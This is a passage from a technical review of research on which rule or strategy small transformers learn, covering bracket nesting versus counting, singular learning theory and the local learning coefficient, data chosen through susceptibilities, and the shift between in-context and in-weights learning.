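To test how well the settings alone predict the outcome, Li and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 150 networks, using depth, number of heads and weight decay, and tested it on the other 120. Given one network that had learned nesting and one that had not, the model ranked them correctly 95% of the time. When the researchers instead held out all 30 networks with a particular depth and weight decay, the figure fell to 54%, close to chance, though predictions from attention patterns held up better. But those 30 networks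 differed only in their seeds and their number of heads, and the number of heads makes no difference. The drop therefore shows that the rule a network learns depends on the seed once depth and weight decay are fixed, not that the effects of depth and weight decay fail to carry over to new settings.

The researchers also analysed 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million weights each, that turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fitted both "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front". The rules differ on sentences such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", which the first-auxiliary rule turns into "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The networks differed essentially only in their seeds, yet they also split into two clusters, one for each rule.

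### A shortcut that resurfaces on new inputs

The first-symbol rule classifies only 75% of the training strings correctly. It gets every acceptable string right, since a properly nested string must start with an opening bracket, but only half of the unacceptable ones. The 18 networks in this cluster scored at least 99% on new strings of the same kinds, so they can't have been using the rule there. They used it only on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. About 55% of those strings start with a closing bracket, which is why the networks' OOD accuracy was about 55%.

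All 18 were among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Every one-layer network with weight decay learned to count. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule survives in a vestigial circuit that helped early in training, and that the network later learned to suppress this circuit on familiar strings. Weight decay would gradually remove such a circuit because the training data no longer keep its weights large.

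Intermediate checkpoints support this. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had an OOD accuracy near 55% earlier in training. The researchers examined these networks at five saved checkpoints and found that, at this accuracy, they almost always based their judgements on the first symbol. Two- and three-layer networks also passed through 55%, but not by relying on the first symbol, so accuracy alone would have been misleading. The researchers did not isolate the circuit, so its existence remains a hypothesis.

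If the hypothesis is right, a network's behaviour on new inputs can depend on a stage of training that can't be detected from how well the final weights fit the training data. Networks that learn to count can settle on counting at about the time they master the training strings, while those that learn nesting often settle on it much later. Stopping training early would therefore change how many networks follow each rule.

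### How much room a solution has

These experiments identify factors that change which rule a network learns, but they don't explain why, for example, a third layer makes counting more common. The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a possible explanation. It assigns each solution a number that researchers can estimate even for nonlinear networks.

The theory concerns Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not move from one weight setting to the next. It starts with a probability distribution over all weight settings, the prior $\varphi(w)$, and updates it on the data. After $n$ examples the result is the posterior,

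$$p(w \mid D_n) \propto \varphi(w)\, \exp(-n L_n(w)),$$

where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on the examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Weight settings that fit badly lose probability exponentially fast as $n$ grows.

Often a whole region of weight settings fits about equally well, and the size of that region matters. Take a solution $w^*$ and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. For small $\epsilon$ this volume behaves like $c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Wang and Murfet define by halving the tolerance:

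$$\lambda(w^*) = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the settings within $\epsilon$ of the minimum loss form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With two weights and loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, they form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the second weight has no effect, $\lambda$ is $1/2$ again. A flatter loss such as $w^4$ gives $\lambda = 1/4$. Each direction in weight space that the data constrain strongly therefore adds $1/2$ to the LLC, and weakly constrained directions add less. A low LLC means that many nearby weight settings do nearly as well.

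To compare two solutions, we need the total posterior probability around each. Near $w^*$, weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. The rest fill a volume of about $V(1/n)$, which shrinks like $n^{-\lambda}$. The total is therefore roughly $\exp(-nL)\,n^{-\lambda}$, where $L$ is the loss at the solution. The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy,

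$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

and the region with the lower free energy has more of the probability. For solutions $A$ and $B$, the log odds are

$$\log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n.$$

Suppose solution $A$ has loss 0.01 and $\lambda = 20$, while $B$ has loss 0 and $\lambda = 60$. They are equally probable when $0.01\,n = 40 \log n$, near $n = 42{,}600$. With fewer examples, $A$ is more probable because the greater volume around it outweighs its worse fit, and with more examples $B$ is more probable because it fits better. The switch is abrupt, since a thousand examples on either side of the crossover already make the odds more than 8,000 to 1 in favour of the more probable solution. This trade-off between volume and fit resembles the one Marty and colleagues describe between the length of a rule and the length of its corrections.

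Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested for this kind of crossover in a network that compresses six inputs into two hidden values and reconstructs them. In one solution, the weights for five of the inputs form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth. In another, the weights for all six form a hexagon. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048 against 0.069) but a higher LLC (8.5 against 7), because handling the sixth input constrains three more weights. The free energy formula, with its constant terms included, predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When the researchers sampled from the posterior, they found the switch between 600 and 700.

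In the bracket task, counting and nesting both reach essentially zero loss, so the first term of the log odds vanishes and the posterior favours the rule with the lower LLC. That rule may still be wrong for new kinds of string. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the theory's result on generalisation, an expected error of $\lambda/n$, but the result covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, where the two rules always agree.

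### Choosing training strings to change the rule

The LLC of a solution depends on the training data. The theory implies that data that raise one rule's LLC without changing the other's would shift the posterior towards the other rule. Wang and Murfet tested whether such data would also shift ordinary training towards that rule.

They estimated LLCs by random sampling. Starting at a trained network's weights $w^*$, they ran gradient descent with added noise and with a penalty that kept the weights close to $w^*$. They then measured how much the loss rose on average:

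$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how widely the samples spread. In a quadratic valley, each direction that the data constrain adds $1/2$ to the estimate, which matches the definition.

A susceptibility measures how such an average would respond to a small change in the data. For a single string $x$ with loss $\ell_x(w)$, it is

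$$\chi_x = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(w) - L(w^*),\; \ell_x(w) - L(w)\big),$$

where the covariance runs over the sampled weights and $L$ is the average loss over the training distribution. A high value predicts that giving $x$ more weight in training will raise the LLC of that solution. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of many different changes to the data from one set of samples, without retraining.

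The procedure had three steps:

1. Wang and Murfet took 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained, all with two or three layers, four heads per layer and weight decay of 0.001, and computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings.
2. They averaged the susceptibilities over the three networks closest to nesting (OOD accuracy about 0.91) and over the three closest to counting (0.111 or less).
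3. They looked for strings on which the two averages differed most.

Two recognisable types of string had high susceptibilities. In the nesting networks these were "almost nested" strings, which are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. In the counting networks they were "almost equal" strings, which have two brackets too many of one kind and in which closing brackets are ahead at least as often as opening ones, as in `))(())`. Some properly nested strings had even more extreme values in the counting networks, but they showed no clear pattern, so the researchers worked with the unacceptable strings.

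Both rules reject every string of either type, so adding these strings to the training data gives no direct evidence about which rule is correct. Training still excludes the strings on which the rules disagree.

The researchers generated about 18,300 almost nested strings and used two copies of each to replace 36,600 of the original unacceptable strings. For the other dataset, they removed 67,100 unacceptable strings and added four copies each of about 19,000 almost equal strings. They then trained 100 new networks on each of these datasets and 100 on the original, using ten seeds for the initial weights and ten for the data order.

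| Training data | Mean OOD accuracy of 100 networks | Change in LLC at nesting solutions | Change in LLC at counting solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Almost nested strings added | 0.004 | large rise | almost none |
| Almost equal strings added | 0.497 | large fall | smaller fall |

As the theory predicted, adding almost nested strings to the training data raised the LLC at nesting solutions but barely changed it at counting solutions, and all 100 retrained networks learned to count.

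Adding almost equal strings was meant to raise the LLC of counting and so shift behaviour towards nesting. Behaviour did shift that way, but the LLC fell everywhere, and it fell most for nesting. The gap between the rules therefore still moved in favour of nesting, so the outcome fits the theory if one uses the measured LLCs. However, the susceptibilities gave the wrong sign for the effect on counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too big for a method that assumes very small ones. That's plausible, since on their figures the almost equal strings became about 20 times as common as before.

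The strings suggest a more direct explanation. In `))(())`, closing brackets are ahead at five of the six positions, so a network that checks nesting has plenty of violations to detect. In `(())))`, they are ahead only at the last two. Almost equal strings may just be easier examples for learning nesting than almost nested ones. This is consistent with the LLC measurements, but someone might have guessed it without them. The researchers compared their new datasets only with the original one, not with strings chosen by intuition or by a simpler score, so the experiment doesn't show how much the susceptibilities contributed to the choice of strings.

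The effect of the data is much better established than the theory behind it. Deliberately changing the training data, with the architecture and training settings held fixed, produced a large change, from 0.310 to 0.004 across 100 networks. We can describe the added strings without mentioning any component inside the network. The stability of the effect across other depths and settings has not yet been tested. Finding the strings required networks that had already learned each rule, so the method can influence which known solution a network learns but can't show in advance what the solutions will be.

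### Whether gradient descent follows the posterior

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas training follows a single path through the weights. The two can give different results, as in the one-weight network $f(x) = w^x$. Its loss is approximately $(w-1)^2$ near $w = 1$ and $(w+1)^2$ near $w = -1$, so both solutions have zero loss and $\lambda = 1/2$. With a prior symmetric about zero, the posterior gives each solution half the probability, however much data there is. But the solution that gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weight, which has no effect on the posterior.

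The bracket task poses a different problem for the formula, which gives odds of $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ between two solutions with equal loss, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the gap between their LLCs. A gap of 1 implies odds of a million to one with a million examples, or 200,000 to one if we count only the distinct strings. Yet training on the original data produces both rules. For the posterior odds to be as even as two to one, the LLCs of counting and nesting would have to agree to within about 0.06, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

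There are two ways to soften this. First, the formula leaves out constant terms, such as the overall volume of each region, and these could be large in a space with 150,000 dimensions. They could offset a difference in LLC, but that too would need a coincidence. Second, training might resemble a posterior at a higher temperature, for which the odds are $(n\beta)^{\Delta\lambda}$. Wang and Murfet sampled with $n\beta = 100$, where an LLC gap of 1 implies odds of only 100 to one. But unless something independent of the outcome fixes the temperature, one can choose it afterwards to match whatever mix of rules appears.

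Wang and Murfet's argument assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours. They call this a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and cite work by Mingard and colleagues and their own retraining results as evidence for it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise describes the theory's connection to the stages of ordinary training as conjectural, although researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models.

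The retraining results support the weaker claim that changes in relative LLC predict the direction in which the mix of rules will move, but they don't support the odds themselves. The predicted direction could be right simply because whatever constrains a solution more tightly also makes it harder for gradient descent to reach.

#### When the two coincide

*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that one kind of training samples exactly from a Bayesian posterior. This is gradient descent on the full dataset, with weight decay and random noise of equal strength in every direction, run until the distribution of the weights stops changing. Weight decay determines the prior, and stronger weight decay concentrates the prior more narrowly around zero.

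Ordinary training differs on both counts because its noise comes from the choice of batches and is generally not equal in all directions, and training stops after a limited number of steps. *Math for AI safety* argues that the two are closer than they appear, because Khan and Rue derived gradient descent with batches, along with many other training methods, as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. But approximating each step doesn't guarantee that a short run will end in each region as often as the posterior implies.

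*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) deals with this problem in a theory of how transformers learn to copy. Noiseless training can get stuck in a poor local minimum, but a posterior with any noise cannot. The theory's predictions match ordinary training there because the researchers discard runs that got stuck. The bracket task doesn't allow this filtering, because a network that settles on counting fits the training data as well as one that has learned nesting.

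Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies what noise does after the loss has already reached zero. A simplified version of his main example has two weights and the loss $x_1^4 x_2^2$. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the solutions form two crossing lines. Along the line $x_2 = 0$, the LLC is $1/2$, and along $x_1 = 0$ it is $1/4$. Suppose training has reached a point on the line $x_2 = 0$. The gradient there is zero, so gradient descent without noise would stay put. With noise, $x_2$ keeps getting knocked slightly away from zero and pushed back, and the average effect on the other weight is a drift

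$$-\frac{2}{x_1}$$

towards the crossing point. The pull grows without limit as the weights get closer. Once they arrive, they move onto the line with the lower LLC and stay there.

This gives the preference for low LLCs a dynamical basis, but the weights can only reach solutions that connect to their starting point through other zero-loss solutions. In the one-weight example, no zero-loss path connects 1 to −1, so the starting weight still determines which one is learned. The theory's prediction for a transformer depends on whether such a path connects counting to nesting, which has to be tested empirically. Larsson's analysis also assumes a smooth (analytic) loss and noise of equal strength in every direction, and it identifies a candidate for the limiting behaviour without proving that the process converges to it.

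#### Transitions that training does not make

Chen and colleagues compared the posterior with ordinary training in their six-input network. They trained on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. Some runs reached the pentagon and then moved to a variant in which the neglected input gets a positive constant as its output. The variant has the same LLC as the hexagon (8.5) but a higher loss (0.062 against 0.048), so the leading terms of the free energy favour the hexagon for any number of examples. But the researchers never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest such a move may be possible but very unlikely at each step, for instance because a region of high loss separates the two.

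They therefore propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some number of examples. A switch in the posterior need not have a matching move in training. In their experiments, each move lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC, as the hypothesis requires, although their analysis was inconclusive for two of the moves. Even if the hypothesis is true, it does little to explain the choice between counting and nesting, because it limits which moves can occur but doesn't predict which of two zero-loss solutions a run will reach.

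That requires knowing the rates at which training moves between regions. In chemistry, for comparison, diamond has a higher free energy than graphite under everyday conditions, but it doesn't turn into graphite in any noticeable time because the energy barrier between them is high.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy predicts how long a transition takes. He used the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which a reaction's rate depends exponentially on an energy, and took that energy to be the change in free energy between the start and end of a transition. He trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs. In 168 of them, accuracy on unseen pairs jumped long after the network had memorised the training pairs, which is known as grokking. In these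 runs, the logarithm of the waiting time varied with the change in free energy in the direction he expected, but the relationship explained little of the variation. The analysis also left out the 332 runs that never made the jump, which a theory of waiting times should account for too.

Lakkapragada ran a second test on 60 networks of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied. The slope of the fitted line changed sign depending on how he detected transitions in the loss curve, and he judged the result inconclusive. Neither test measured the height of the barrier that a transition has to cross. Two transitions can lower the free energy by the same amount but take very different times if one has a much higher barrier, so a weak correlation is unsurprising. He leaves it to future work to find a way to estimate the barriers.

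Some researchers avoid comparing distant solutions. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of a trained network's weights as a "local Bayesian model", with a prior centred on those weights. The LLC then measures how tightly the data constrain the solution that training reached, which doesn't require gradient descent to sample the whole posterior. But a local model of a network that learned counting doesn't show how often other runs will learn nesting.

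## In-context learning or memorisation: predicting which strategy a transformer uses

For some small tasks, researchers can write down two strategies exactly and predict which one a transformer will use at each stage of training. One is in-context learning, which means solving a task from examples in the prompt. The other is in-weights learning, which means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. Researchers have got further here than with the bracket networks, where they can't yet calculate in advance how many will learn to count.

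### Prompts that allow two strategies

Suppose each training prompt shows two handwritten characters with number labels, followed by a third character that the network has to label. In one prompt, the first character is labelled 24, the second is labelled 25, and the third is another drawing of the first, so the right answer is 24. If that character is labelled 24 whenever it appears in training, the network can either find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label, or store the link between the character and 24 in its weights and ignore the examples.

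Both strategies work on every training prompt, so researchers need other prompts to tell them apart:

- New items or new labels: the prompt contains characters that were absent from training, or familiar ones with reassigned labels. Only copying from the prompt gives the right answer.
- No matching example: the query is a familiar character, but the prompt has no example of it. Only a stored association helps.
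- Swapped labels: the first character now has the label 25 and the second has 24. A network that copies answers 25, and one that relies on its weights answers 24.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, tested networks with new items and with missing examples. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, also swapped labels. This shows which strategy dominates when a network has learned both.

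### Data that favour one strategy, and a skill that fades

In *Data distributional properties drive emergent in-context learning in transformers* (2022), Chan and colleagues showed that the strategy depends on the training data. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. The transformer learned in context when the data contained many characters, most of them rare, and were bursty, meaning that the prompt included examples of the query's character. With other mixtures, it quickly developed in-weights learning (memorisation) but never in-context learning.

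*The transient nature of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (Singh, Chan and others, 2023) then studied 12-layer transformers trained for much longer. Each prompt contained eight labelled drawings, three of which showed the same character as the query. In-context learning appeared early but later faded as in-weights learning took over. The training loss kept falling as this happened, so tracking it alone would not have revealed that the more general skill was disappearing.

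*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the Omniglot experiment with fixed labels and averages over four seeds. In-context accuracy again rose early and then declined as in-weights accuracy improved. Networks that had grown from shallower ones, or that passed their input through the same layers repeatedly, relied more on the prompt than ordinary networks of the same effective depth.

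Increasing the number of classes favours in-context learning over memorisation in very different systems, but the number needed varies. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) reports the switch in a one-layer transformer design made of transistors. Training with 10 classes encouraged memorisation and 100 encouraged in-context learning, whereas Nguyen and Reddy's network needed about 10,000 classes to switch to in-context learning.

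### A race between copying and memorising

One explanation for the threshold is that a network runs out of capacity to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy tested this with $K$ random items, each a list of 63 numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Each prompt contained $N = 100$ labelled items and then repeated one of them without its label. The network had one attention layer, which can compare items in the prompt, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of layers of ordinary neurons. Networks memorised the labels and failed on new items when $K$ was well below 10,000. When $K$ was well above that, they copied the label from the matching example in the prompt and failed when that example was missing.

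To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model in which attention only copies, the MLP only memorises, and the network adds their outputs. The attention part has two weights. One, $\beta$, sets how strongly a matching item attracts attention, and the other, $w$, sets how strongly the copied label affects the answer. Early in training they follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}.$$

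Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts near $1/2$ and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. The other factor, $c_2$, also depends on the MLP and stays between 0 and 1. Because $c_1$ multiplies both equations, memorisation slows in-context learning by removing the error that drives it. The same thing happens in gradient starvation, where learning one feature slows the learning of another.

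Suppose first that the MLP memorises nothing, so $c_1$ stays at $1/2$, and that $w$ starts at zero and $\beta$ at $\beta_0$. If we ignore the $c_2$ term, dividing the first equation by the second gives $dw/d\beta = 1/w$, so $w^2 = 2(\beta - \beta_0)$. Substituting this into the second equation and integrating gives the time needed to learn copying:

$$t_{\mathrm{ICL}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\; e^{-\beta_0}.$$

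If the MLP does memorise, the network learns copying only if

$$t_{\mathrm{ICL}} < I_K(\infty), \qquad I_K(\infty) = 2\int_0^{\infty} c_1\, dt.$$

The integral $I_K(\infty)$ measures how long the MLP takes to memorise $K$ items. When Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs separately on 500 to 50,000 items, the integral was always finite and grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$, so their MLP could memorise every item but took longer when there were more. If the MLP had lacked the capacity to memorise them all, $c_1$ would never have reached zero, the integral would have been infinite, and the network would always have learned to copy eventually.

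At the threshold of about 10,000 items, memorising and learning to copy take the same time. With 1,000 items, memorising takes only $0.1^{0.7} \approx 0.2$ times as long as learning to copy, so the network memorises and never learns to copy. With 50,000 items, memorising takes about 3.1 times as long, so the network learns to copy first.

Longer prompts make copying slower to learn, so the threshold should rise as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in the original transformer. This is a close match, although the 0.7 is itself a measured value. The theory also leaves out a constant, so it predicts how the threshold changes with $N$ but not its value, which is near 10,000.

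The theory also explains why the seed sometimes matters. The time $t_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ depends exponentially on $\beta_0$, which varies between seeds. Near the threshold, this variation can change which strategy the network learns first, though it rarely does so far from the threshold. With 9,666 items and about 250 seeds, most networks either learned to copy early or never did. There was a similar dependence on seeds in the bracket experiments, but no equation for it.

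A less obvious prediction is that unequal label counts encourage copying. In a random prompt, +1 and −1 rarely appear equally often, and the more common label is slightly more likely to be the right answer. This small advantage pushes $w$ in the direction that leads to copying. When the researchers gave every prompt exactly 50 of each label, far fewer networks learned to copy, and the threshold rose sharply.

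In this model, in-context learning fades only if weight decay acts more strongly on the attention part than on the MLP. After the network has learned to copy, its loss is roughly

$$\mathcal{L} \approx c_3\, e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda_w w^2}{2},$$

where $c_3$ shrinks as the MLP slowly memorises and $\lambda_w$ is the strength of weight decay on $w$. The loss is lowest when $w e^{w} = c_3/\lambda_w$. If $c_3$ is 742 times $\lambda_w$, then $w = 5$ and copying dominates. Once $c_3$ has fallen to a tenth of $\lambda_w$, $w$ is only about 0.09. Without weight decay on $w$, the network keeps its ability to copy.

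Nguyen and Reddy had to measure how fast memorisation proceeds. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives this speed for documents that mix words from $D$ topics, with a vocabulary of $V$ words. A specialised solution has to learn about $DV$ numbers, while an in-context solution that predicts the next word from the counts of earlier words has to learn about $V^2$, however many topics there are. With 100 words and 1,000 topics, the specialised solution has to learn about 100,000 numbers and the in-context solution about 10,000. With enough topics, the transformer therefore learns the in-context solution first, uses it for a while, and then shifts to the specialised one. The paper reports that the theory, which has no fitted parameters, agrees with the behaviour of trained transformers.

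### Weighing fit against complexity

Nguyen and Reddy's equations still refer to parts of the network. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted a transformer's outputs without looking at its weights. They studied three tasks: estimating the contents of an urn from a sequence of balls, linear regression from examples in the prompt, and classification of labelled items. In the urn and regression tasks, each training prompt came from one of $D$ fixed sources, such as an urn. In the classification task, each prompt combined several of $D$ fixed labelled items.

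In the urn task, both strategies use the prompt. A memorising predictor $M$ uses it to infer which training urn produced the balls, then predicts with that urn's proportions. A generalising predictor $G$ adds one to the count of each colour and predicts with the resulting proportions. Suppose there are two training urns, one with 30% red balls and one with 90%, and a new urn produces 60 red balls out of 100. The 30% urn fits these draws better, so $M$ gives the next ball a 30% chance of being red. $G$ gives $61/102$, or about 60%. $M$ makes better predictions than $G$ on sequences from the training urns because it uses their exact proportions.

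Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as Bayesian updating between the two predictors. Let $t$ be the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ the average loss of $G$ minus that of $M$ on the training tasks, and $C_M$ and $C_G$ the complexities of the predictors. The log odds in favour of $M$ are

$$\eta(t, D) = \gamma\, t^{1-a}\, \Delta L(D) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(C_M^{\,b} - C_G^{\,b}\big),$$

and the predicted output of the network is a weighted average,

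$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}\,M \;+\; \frac{1}{1+e^{\eta}}\,G.$$

The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's program, together with any data it needs, and taking the smallest file. $M$ must store all the training tasks, so its file grows with $D$. The exponent $1-a$ allows for networks learning less from each extra step than an ideal Bayesian learner would. The researchers fitted the only free parameters, $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$, to the transformer's outputs.

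To see how the switch works, suppose that $a = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.1$ and the complexity term is 10 (made-up values, chosen for easy arithmetic):

| Training steps | Log odds $\eta$ | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 5 | 99.3% |

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later, $M$'s better fit outweighs its complexity. Doubling the complexity term moves the switch from 10,000 to 40,000 steps. With more tasks, $M$ becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the switching time should grow faster than the number of tasks. This trade-off resembles the one between loss and the local learning coefficient in the free energy formula. Wurgaft and colleagues note that Carroll and colleagues reached a similar formula from singular learning theory, but could apply it only qualitatively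 because they couldn't estimate the complexity of these idealised predictors.

The researchers drew 72 maps of behaviour against training time and number of tasks, each from 11 training runs. They used 80% of the points to fit the parameters and the rest for testing. On average, the predictions reached an $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression, an agreement of 0.92 for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. An earlier method that fitted the mixture separately at each point would have needed over 900 parameters for many of these maps, instead of three.

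The test points lie on the same grid as the fitted ones, so the test is closer to interpolation than to forecasting a new kind of run. The comparison also covers only prompts from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues leave predictions on new tasks to future work, although these matter most for out-of-distribution behaviour. Someone also has to specify both predictors beforehand, so the method can't reveal a strategy that nobody expected.

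The switching times are a harder test. Runs of 100,000 steps were long enough to show the switch with up to 128 urns. For 256 and 512 urns, the researchers trained for 2 million and 10 million steps respectively, gradually lowering the learning rate. The switching time grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted, but in these two longest runs the switch came later than the formula implies.

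The complexity measure is probably the weakest part of the theory. In three classification settings, transformers memorised a few items more readily than the compressed file sizes predicted, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in those settings to improve the fit. The theory also doesn't explain why wider MLPs memorise more. It reproduces this effect only because the fitted exponent $b$ falls as width increases.

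### Strategies that share circuits

Singh and colleagues studied what happens inside a transformer as in-context learning appears and then fades. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on 12,800 kinds of character, with two labelled drawings in each prompt. In-context learning faded in these networks, as it had in the larger networks of 2023. It gave way to a strategy they call context-constrained in-weights learning, in which the network has memorised which label belongs to the character but has to find that label in the prompt. The networks chose the correct label 98.7% of the time when it was in the prompt, even next to the wrong character, but did hardly better than chance when it was missing.

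The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training prompts. Both used the second layer to copy a label into the answer, but the first layer changed. At first, it passed information about each character to the label beside it, so that the second layer could find the label next to the matching character. Later, each position in the first layer mostly attended to itself, and the second layer selected the label stored for the query. To test whether the change was in the first layer, the researchers gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training. Except at checkpoints from an initial period, this barely altered the networks' behaviour. When the researchers instead froze the first layer at a checkpoint, the strategy stopped changing.

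Strategies that share a layer both compete and cooperate, which the researchers call "coopetition". To show the cooperation, they reshuffled the labels between prompts so that only in-context learning could work. Training got stuck on a long plateau, although one might expect in-context learning to appear sooner under these conditions. A new network learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. Second layers from networks trained only on prompts that required the hybrid strategy also helped, provided those networks had seen between about 10 million and 32 million prompts. After that, the layer had apparently become too specialised.

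They then wrote down a small model of these interactions. Four vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ stand for parts of the circuits, stars mark their ideal values, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2.$$

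The first bracket represents in-context learning and the next factor represents the hybrid strategy. Both use $b$ and $c$, while the last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. Since $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160, gradient descent learns $a$ faster. But when $\mu$ is above zero, in-context learning alone can't bring the loss to zero, so $d$ eventually dominates and $a$ shrinks.

If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy should last. To imitate this in the data, the researchers made the example in the prompt exactly the same drawing as the query, which removes the difficulty of matching two different drawings. In-context learning then persisted in the small networks and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. This is a strong result for a model with so few parts, but it doesn't favour a theory based on circuits over one that ignores them, because Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also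 predicts it. Exact copies reduce the loss of the generalising strategy, which shrinks $\Delta L$ in the formula and delays or prevents the switch.

### Where the explanations come apart

The experiment with reshuffled labels is harder for the other theories to explain. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, memorisation can only slow in-context learning, so removing the option to memorise should speed it up. But in Singh and colleagues' networks, removing the hybrid strategy made in-context learning much slower. Both results can be right, because Nguyen and Reddy assume that copying and memorising use separate parts, while Singh and colleagues found a shared layer. Two networks with differently arranged circuits could therefore respond in opposite ways to the same change in the data. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues has no term for how circuits are arranged. It compares strategies once the network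 can carry them out, so the researchers exclude the earliest part of training.

The formula also predicts the same mixture for every random seed, given the number of tasks and steps, and at the switch it weights the two strategies equally. Nguyen and Reddy's networks near the threshold didn't all settle on such a mixture, since some copied and others never learned to. An average over seeds could still match a prediction of 50%, but it would describe few of the individual networks. Optimiser settings, which the formula leaves out, can also affect the result. Some networks stopped short of full memorisation, and lowering the learning rate during training brought them closer to the prediction. In the regression task this worked after 500 warm-up steps, in which the learning rate gradually rises, but failed after 5,000.

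The theory that ignores weights has an advantage in explaining similar behaviour in networks that don't have similar circuits. Accounts of why in-context learning fades often refer to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of something in the prompt and copy what followed it. The urn task doesn't need induction heads, and Wurgaft and colleagues' one-layer transformers never formed them, but the networks still generalised first and memorised later. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) derives the same rise and fall of in-context learning for models with fixed features, which can't learn circuits, and does so without fitting curves to training runs. The circuits that Singh and colleagues found may therefore explain how the switch happens in their networks, but they can't be necessary for a switch in general.

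Speed and capacity may also both matter, at different numbers of tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. They found two thresholds:

- Below $K_1^*$, the network memorises the chains before it learns to predict from the pairs of neighbouring states in the prompt. The relative speed at which the circuits form sets this threshold.
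- Between $K_1^*$ and $K_2^*$, the network learns the general strategy first and later memorises.
- Above $K_2^*$, it appears unable to store the chains reliably, so the general strategy should last indefinitely.

Between the thresholds, the general strategy lasted for a time roughly proportional to $(K_2^* - K)^{-2}$, so halving the distance to $K_2^*$ makes it last about four times as long.

Wurgaft and colleagues instead expect that a network trained for long enough will eventually memorise, unless the memorising and generalising predictors become nearly identical. They found that, even with many tasks, their networks' outputs kept moving towards the memorising predictor relative to the generalising one. A network that still generalises after ten million steps is compatible with both views. Measuring the switching time at several values of $K$ would be more informative, because Gibson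 and colleagues' formula implies that this time becomes infinite at a particular number of chains.

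## Grokking: one phenomenon explained by training dynamics and by circuits

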